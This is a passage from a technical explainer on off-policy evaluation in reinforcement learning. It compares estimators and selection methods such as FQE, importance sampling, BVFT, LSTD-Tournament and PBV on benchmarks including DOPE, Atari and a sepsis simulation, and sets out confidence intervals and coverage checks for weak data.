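so a million recorded episodes are worth about 85,000 from the target policy. If the behaviour policy picks the first action only 20 per cent of the time, the second moment is about 155 million, and a million episodes are worth less than one. The environment and the amount of data are the same in both cases.

Voloshin and colleagues found that no estimator was consistently best. FQE did best among the direct methods when data was limited. In environments small enough for a separate entry per state, a marginalised-weight estimator was highly competitive when episodes were long and the evaluated policy differed greatly from the one that collected the data. When the state was an image, it could do worse than other direct methods. Self-normalised importance sampling is biased, but it was usually more accurate than ordinary importance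 sampling.

Two features of these experiments limit what we can conclude from them about weak data. First, the behaviour policy always gave some probability to every action the target policy might take, so the experiments don't cover cases where it never takes some of those actions. Second, the experiments measure how accurately estimators predict a policy's value, not how well they rank policies. The score is the mean squared error divided by the square of the target policy's true value, so it doesn't account for the gap in value between policies.

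### Ninety policies on Atari

The easier part of DOPE might suggest that FQE ranks policies well when the data comes from an agent's training and the candidates learned from similar data. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, who proved that choosing policies can be as hard as evaluating them, tested a setting like this on two Atari games, Seaquest and Breakout. They trained 90 policies with conservative Q-learning, an offline method that discourages high value estimates for actions missing from the data. The policies differed in training time and in how strongly the method discouraged these estimates. The researchers then used FQE to estimate the value of every policy on five datasets.

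The correlation between true and estimated performance was 0.12 on Seaquest and 0.02 on Breakout. These are Kendall correlations, which are not directly comparable with the Spearman correlations in DOPE. Kendall's measure is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}-\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If there are no ties, 0.12 means FQE ordered 56 per cent of the pairs correctly and 0.02 means 51 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

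The result may slightly understate how well the estimators rank policies. Each point in the published chart is one policy on one dataset. If the correlation pools all 450 points, and the estimates for every policy are higher on one dataset than on another, the correlation would fall even if the order within each dataset were right.

A second test had similar results. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues took a million recorded steps from different stages of an agent's training, and used half to train the candidates and half to choose among them. They did this separately for candidates from the first and second halves of training. Neither FQE nor their own method, IBES, consistently beat choosing a candidate at random. FQE's results also varied a lot between datasets.

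Data from a training run therefore doesn't guarantee a good ranking. The Atari policies act on images, while the tasks in the easier part of DOPE supply measurements such as joint positions and speeds. The experiment can't show whether this difference is the cause, and Liu and colleagues point instead to coverage. Nobody had made sure that the data included the actions that all the candidate policies would take.

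### Later results on the same datasets

DOPE's published scores are from 2021. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) describes a newer method, energy-based simulators, as the state of the art on DOPE and significantly better than earlier methods. These simulators score how plausible each possible next state is. The paper credits them to a 2024 paper by Chen and others.

Goli and colleagues tested STITCH-OPE, their diffusion method, on the medium datasets. Its rank correlations were 0.76 on Hopper and 0.63 on Walker2d, compared with 0.19 and 0.44 for the best 2021 results.

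Part of this apparent progress comes from the test rather than the method, since the older estimators also scored higher when Goli and colleagues ran them.

| Estimator, medium data | Hopper, 2021 | Hopper, 2025 | Walker2d, 2021 | Walker2d, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FQE | −0.29 | 0.17 | −0.09 | 0.41 |
| Importance sampling | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.25 | 0.51 |
| Doubly robust | −0.31 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

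Between the two studies, the doubly robust estimator's correlation on Hopper rose by a full point, taking its ranking from clearly wrong to nearly as good as STITCH-OPE's. The 2025 test used ten candidates instead of 11, episodes of 768 steps, and its own implementations and settings. With so few candidates, such small changes can alter a ranking, so comparing estimators within one study is safer than comparing them across two. Within the 2025 study, STITCH-OPE's correlation averaged 0.75 over the three robots, compared with 0.50 for a one-step simulator and 0.18 for FQE. Goli and colleagues did not test the energy-based simulators.

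They also did not test random or expert data on these robots, so the gain is shown only for data from a partly trained policy. The KROPE features that Pavse and colleagues proposed in 2024 may help with purely random data, but their test measured errors instead of rankings.

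## What can an evaluator do when only weak or random data exists?

On D4RL's random data, none of the five DOPE estimators ranked policies reliably. An evaluator with similar data can still run several useful checks before trusting any estimate. These require only the recorded states and actions and the actions the target policy would choose.

### Checking the data first

The *effective sample size* measures how many records actually contribute to a weighted estimate:

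$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of records if all the weights $w_i$ are the same, and 1 if a single record has all the weight. In *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) recommend discarding any set of estimated weights whose effective sample size is below 1 or 5 per cent of the number of records. The random data in the earlier 20-step example would fail this test, because its million episodes were worth about 50 from the target policy, or 0.005 per cent.

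A high effective sample size is only weak evidence that an estimate is reliable, although a low one is a clear warning. If the dataset lacks the rare episodes with enormous weights, the remaining weights look too even, which inflates the effective sample size. It can also stay high when the data lacks actions that the new policy would take. Suppose doctors always gave the standard dose, and a new rule would give 30 per cent of patients a higher dose that nobody has tried. Those patients' records get a weight of 0 and all the others a weight of 1, so the effective sample size is 70 per cent of the number of records.

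The average weight reveals this problem. Correct weights average 1 when the data covers everything the target policy does, but here they average 0.7. The missing 0.3 is the share of patients for whom the records contain no relevant outcome. Self-normalised importance sampling hides the shortfall because it divides by the sum of the weights.

An evaluator can also check overlap directly by fitting a model of the doctors' choices and counting how often it gives the new rule's dose a probability of at least, say, 1 per cent. This check finds untried actions in recorded states, but it misses states that rarely appear in the data. In the example where one "right" ends the episode, the overlap looks perfect even though only about two random episodes in a million reach the twentieth choice.

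With a linear estimator, the evaluator can also use the features to compute the low-shift ratio $C$, which is the largest eigenvalue of $\Lambda^{-1}\overline\Lambda$, and the eigenvalues of $\gamma L$, which determine whether FQE converges. Neither calculation shows whether the features can represent the true values. If they omit the dose, an untried dose has the same features as the standard one, so neither calculation can detect the difference.

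### Choosing an estimator without knowing the truth

An analyst using FQE has to choose a network architecture, a learning rate and a number of training rounds. In ordinary prediction, the analyst would try several settings and keep the one that best predicts held-out outcomes, but here the held-out records contain no outcomes of the target policy. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because people use offline evaluation to choose the settings of a learning algorithm and then have to choose the settings of the evaluation.

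The average squared temporal-difference (TD) error, the obvious score for a candidate Q-function, can be lower for a wrong candidate than for the true Q-function when the environment's transitions are random. This score is the average squared Bellman error computed from individual records.

For example, suppose a patient's test result is good or bad with equal probability. A good result always leads to a reward of 100 and a bad one to 0, without discounting. The true values are 50 before the test, 100 after a good result and 0 after a bad one. A wrong candidate gives values of 60, 85 and 35 instead. Half of the records come from before the test and half from after.

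| Score (lower is better) | True function | Wrong function |
|---|---|---|
| Squared TD error | 1,250 | 675 |
| BVFT | 0 | 362.5 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 0 | 375 |

The true function has a higher squared TD error than the wrong one because the test result is always 50 points better or worse than expected. The wrong function has smaller TD errors at the test result, and this reduction is larger than the error it adds after the test.

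Batch value-function tournament (BVFT) compares every pair of candidates. For each pair, it groups records that have about the same value under each candidate. Within each group, it averages the reward plus the next estimate, then squares the difference between that average and the candidate's own value. The pre-test records all fall into one group, so their good and bad results cancel in the average. A candidate's final score is its worst from these comparisons.

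*Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Jiang, 2021) turned this idea into a practical method. BVFT has its own setting, how close two values must be to count as the same. If each group contains only one record, nothing averages out and the score is the squared TD error again. If the groups are too coarse, they mix records with different values. Zhang and Jiang try several settings and keep the one with the lowest score. On Atari games, the method sometimes needed only a twentieth as much data as selection with FQE. It did worse on tasks with continuous actions, where the learning algorithms' own value functions were often poor.

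LSTD-Tournament, which Liu, Zhao and colleagues proposed, needs no groups. For candidate $Q_i$, it computes

$$\max_k\left|\frac1n\sum_{(s,a,r,s')} Q_k(s,a)\big(Q_i(s,a)-r-\gamma Q_i(s',\pi(s'))\big)\right|$$

This method doesn't square the TD error, so random noise averages out. Multiplying the error by another candidate's values shows whether the remaining error follows a pattern. In the example, the wrong function's error scores 12.5 when multiplied by that function's own values, but 375 when multiplied by the true function's values. According to the theory for this method, halving the permitted error requires four times as much data, compared with 16 times for BVFT.

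Liu and colleagues compared methods on Hopper, using 15 candidates from simulators that differed in gravity or noise level. The 3,200 recorded steps came from a randomised version of one of the target policies. LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable method, while some competitors did better in one environment and very badly in another. BVFT mostly made the same choices as squared TD error, perhaps because there was too little data to form useful groups. Most methods became less accurate when the target policy's data was replaced with data from a very different policy.

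BVFT and LSTD-Tournament both assume that some candidate is close to the truth. BVFT's basic guarantee also requires data on every state and action. LSTD-Tournament's guarantee requires an invertible matrix, which is another form of coverage condition, and it becomes weak when two candidates are nearly identical, as often happens when they differ only in learning rate.

Pairwise Bellman validation (PBV), by van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, avoids this last problem by multiplying the TD error by the difference between two candidates. If one candidate is correct, this difference is the other's error. PBV also subtracts a penalty so that a bad candidate can't make a good one look poor. Its guarantee still needs a condition on the data. It is sufficient that no state-action pair is more than $1/\gamma^2$ times as common one step later as in the data, which is similar to the low-shift condition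 but stricter.

### How much does a better selector help?

Van der Laan and colleagues compared these methods on the Hopper benchmark and on D4RL data. The D4RL test had 220 cases, one for each combination of four robots, five kinds of data from random to expert, and 11 target policies. Each case had 60 FQE fits to choose from. The table gives the average error in the policy's estimated value, in units of return for Hopper and as a share of the range between the best and worst target policies' values for D4RL.

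| Selector | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | D4RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| LSTD-Tournament (basic form) | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

The tournaments were clearly better than squared TD error everywhere, but still poor on D4RL. All the true values lie between 0 and 1 on this scale, so an evaluator who knew the range could guess 0.5 for every policy and never be off by more than 0.5. The selected fits were off by more than that on average. Sixteen times as much validation data hardly changed the result. If all 60 fits are wrong, the selector will choose a wrong one however much validation data it has.

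Using different data helped far more. When each recorded episode followed one of the 11 policies at random, so that about one episode in 11 came from the target policy, PBV's error fell from 0.599 to 0.091. If the 11 policies were evenly spaced, neighbours would differ by 0.1, so with an error of 0.091 PBV could tell distant policies apart but often not adjacent ones.

Checking the effective sample size would not have alerted the evaluator to the D4RL cases, because at least one set of estimated weights passed the 5 per cent screen in every case. Estimated weights can look even because the fitted model does not capture how uneven the true weights are.

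Random data can be enough to rank policies in a small problem. In Tang and Wiens's sepsis simulation, where doctors chose treatments uniformly at random, FQE's ranking of the 96 policies had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ranking, compared with 0.74 for weighted importance sampling and 0.64 for a doubly robust estimator. The simulation has 1,440 states and eight actions, and episodes last at most 20 steps. With 10,000 episodes, the data could contain up to 17 records per state-action pair on average, which is far better coverage than a walking robot would get from random movements.

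Tang and Wiens also limited FQE's training targets to the range of possible returns. Any evaluator who knows the range of rewards can do this. It would have prevented the estimates in the thousands on CartPole, although an evaluator can learn little about a policy from an estimate stuck at the limit.

FQE's results were fairly stable once it ran for at least ten rounds. The learning algorithm's own value estimates were a poor guide, with a rank correlation below 0.3. When the data came from a nearly optimal policy that acted at random 10 per cent of the time, regret was generally slightly higher than with purely random data.

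Importance sampling gives zero weight to any episode that departs from a deterministic target policy even once, so evaluators often *soften* the policy by letting it take other actions with a small probability $\varepsilon$, which they must choose. With eight actions and $\varepsilon=0.01$, one departure divides an episode's weight by 693 instead of reducing it to zero, although the estimate is then for a slightly different policy. Tang and Wiens had the lowest regret with $\varepsilon=0.1$, but a policy softened that much would depart from the original at least once in 88 per cent of 20-step episodes.

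### Reporting an interval, or "cannot tell"

An evaluator with a single estimate for each policy can always rank the policies, even when the data doesn't justify a ranking. Confidence intervals give the evaluator a reason not to rank them when the estimates are too uncertain.

The simplest construction uses importance sampling. Multiply each episode's return by its weight, and call the result $x_i$. The estimate is the average of the $x_i$, and with $n$ episodes an approximate 95 per cent interval is

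$$\bar x\pm1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $x_i$. To compare two policies, the evaluator does the same with the difference between their weighted returns in each episode.

Suppose 10,000 patients each received a standard or a higher dose, decided by a coin flip. Survival counts as 100 and death as 0. Rule 1 gives everybody the higher dose, and 80 per cent of patients survive on it. Rule 2 gives the standard dose to one identifiable fifth of the patients, of whom only 70 per cent then survive. The true values are therefore 80 and 78. If the estimates match them, the intervals are:

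| Quantity | Estimate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Value of rule 1 | 80 | 78.1 to 81.9 |
| Value of rule 2 | 78 | 76.1 to 79.9 |
| Difference | 2 | 0.5 to 3.5 |

The separate intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference excludes zero because both rules treat four-fifths of the patients the same way. An evaluator who assumed the two estimates were independent would get an interval from −0.7 to 4.7 and miss the improvement.

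This suggests a rule. The evaluator recommends the new policy if the whole interval for the difference is above zero, rejects it if the whole interval is below zero, and otherwise reports that the data are insufficient to tell which policy is better. In the 20-step hospital example, a million randomly treated patients gave an estimate with a standard deviation of 14 points, so the interval would extend about 28 points either way. With a gap of 10 points between the policies, the evaluator would usually have to report that the data are insufficient.

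An evaluator who tests many candidate policies needs wider confidence intervals. If 20 policies are all exactly as good as the current one and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one appears significantly better is about 40 per cent.

An interval also can't reveal bias, as the test with real students showed, or make up for rare episodes that the data lacks.

If actions are missing from the data, the evaluator can instead calculate the worst and best cases. The rule discussed earlier would give 30 per cent of patients an untried dose. If 75 per cent of the other patients survive, overall survival would be between 52.5 per cent (everyone on the new dose dies) and 82.5 per cent (everyone on it lives). More records would not narrow this range, but medical knowledge might. If doctors are sure that at least 60 per cent would survive on the new dose, the lower limit rises to 70.5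 per cent. If survival under the current policy is 75 per cent, the evaluator still cannot tell which policy is better, because 75 per cent falls within the narrower range.

### Ranking policies without estimating their values

Some methods score policies without estimating their values. Irpan and colleagues proposed one in 2019, called *off-policy classification*, for tasks that end in success or failure. It treats an action as good if success is still possible afterwards. Every action in a successful episode must then be good, while actions in failed episodes may be good or bad. A Q-function scores well if it gives higher values to the known good actions than to actions in general. The method therefore needs successes in the data, and random behaviour on a hard task may produce almost none.

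Supervised ranking, the approach of Jin, Zhang and colleagues, learns a scoring rule from policies whose performance is already known and applies it to new ones. A robotics laboratory may have dozens of tested policies to learn from, but a hospital that has only ever used one policy does not.

*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares a robot policy's actions with those of human experts. The usual score is the mean squared error over whole demonstrations. Most of a demonstration is spent moving the arm from one place to another, where many paths are equally good, so harmless differences in path dominate the score. The paper's method uses a vision-language model to find the short intervals that decide success, such as grasping a bottle, and measures the error only there. It also smooths the predicted actions as the robot would when running the policy, and allows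 for small differences in timing.

The test covered 27 policies on a simulated benchmark with 49 tasks. Because a lower error should mean a better policy, the ideal rank correlation is −1. The new score reached −0.87 and the usual one −0.61. Choosing by the usual score gave a policy whose success rate was 42.5 percentage points below the best, while choosing by the new score gave the best policy. Restricting the usual score to the critical intervals, without the other changes, improved its correlation to −0.78.

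The usual error and the new score differed most on policies trained on different amounts of data. The usual error had a correlation of +0.90, meaning it ranked the policies almost backwards, while the new score had a correlation of −0.70. On tasks missing from the training data, the new score's correlation was −0.69, and the policy selected using it was 12 points below the best.

Results on real robots were less consistent. Huang and colleagues compared four policies, each trained on a different amount of data. The new score ranked the policies perfectly in three of four tests when the same people had collected the training and validation demonstrations, but it sometimes failed when different people had collected the two sets. On a task where the robot pulls out a plug, the correlation in new surroundings was +0.40. With only four policies, this could easily be chance, but a different demonstrator's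 style can also make a good policy look wrong.

This approach doesn't work with weak or random data. If policies are scored by how closely they match a weak policy's actions, the weak policy itself scores best. If they are scored against random actions that don't depend on the state, the expected squared error is the variance of those actions plus the squared distance between the policy's action and their average. A policy that always takes the average action therefore scores best, and for many robots that means hardly moving.

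### Saving computation and using a few trials

Running FQE on many candidates is slow, so Tang and Wiens select in two stages. Weighted importance sampling, which needs only one fitted model for all candidates, first reduces the 96 policies to 24, and FQE then ranks those. At 20 rounds per policy, FQE takes 480 regressions instead of 1,920. Regret was no higher than with FQE on all 96, except when there were very few episodes. With only 500 episodes, importance sampling was too noisy to choose the 24 well.

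Both stages use the same old records, so the method saves computation but doesn't reduce the number of trials on patients. An offline ranking can reduce that number, however. In the same simulation, the best policy was usually among the top five. A trial needs about 900 patients per policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between survival rates of 80 and 85 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Testing five policies would take about 4,500 patients, compared with about 86,000 for all 96.

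New data from the target policy is far more informative than old random data. By the earlier calculation for importance sampling over 20 steps, 900 patients treated under the new rule provide as much information as 18 million treated at random.

*Active* policy selection uses the result of each trial to decide which policy to try next. The offline estimates are the starting guesses, and a result for one policy also updates the estimates for others that would choose similar actions. The evaluator can then drop policies that are clearly worse instead of giving each the full number of trials. How many trials this avoids depends on how good the starting guesses are, and with weak data they may be poor.

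### Staying close to the data

If no trials are possible, the evaluator can consider only policies that differ from the old one in well-recorded ways. The one-step method of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, which estimates the behaviour policy's Q-function and improves the policy once, needs no value estimate for the new policy. The reason is an exact formula for the value gap between a new policy $\pi$ and the behaviour policy $\beta$:

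$$V^{\pi}-V^{\beta}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[Q^{\beta}(s,\pi(s))-V^{\beta}(s)\big]$$

Here $V^{\beta}(s)$ is the value of continuing from state $s$ under the behaviour policy. If the new policy's action is at least as good as the behaviour policy's average in every state, the right-hand side can't be negative, so the new policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy. The evaluator may still not know how much better it is.

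This test uses only the behaviour policy's Q-function, so it avoids the problem of unrecorded next actions. Van der Laan and colleagues note that the condition for PBV holds automatically when the data comes from the long-run behaviour of the policy under evaluation, so the evaluator can also choose between fits more safely. The data must still contain enough examples of the actions that the new policy would change.

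However, the test can reject a policy whose changes help only when made together. Suppose the first choice is between a safe treatment worth 0.5 and a risky one worth 1 with good follow-up care and 0 with poor follow-up. The old policy provides good follow-up 30 per cent of the time, so the risky treatment is worth only 0.3 under it. One step of improvement chooses the safe treatment and switches to good follow-up, for a total value of 0.5. The risky treatment with good follow-up would be worth 1, but finding that out means evaluating a policy that differs from the old one at both steps.
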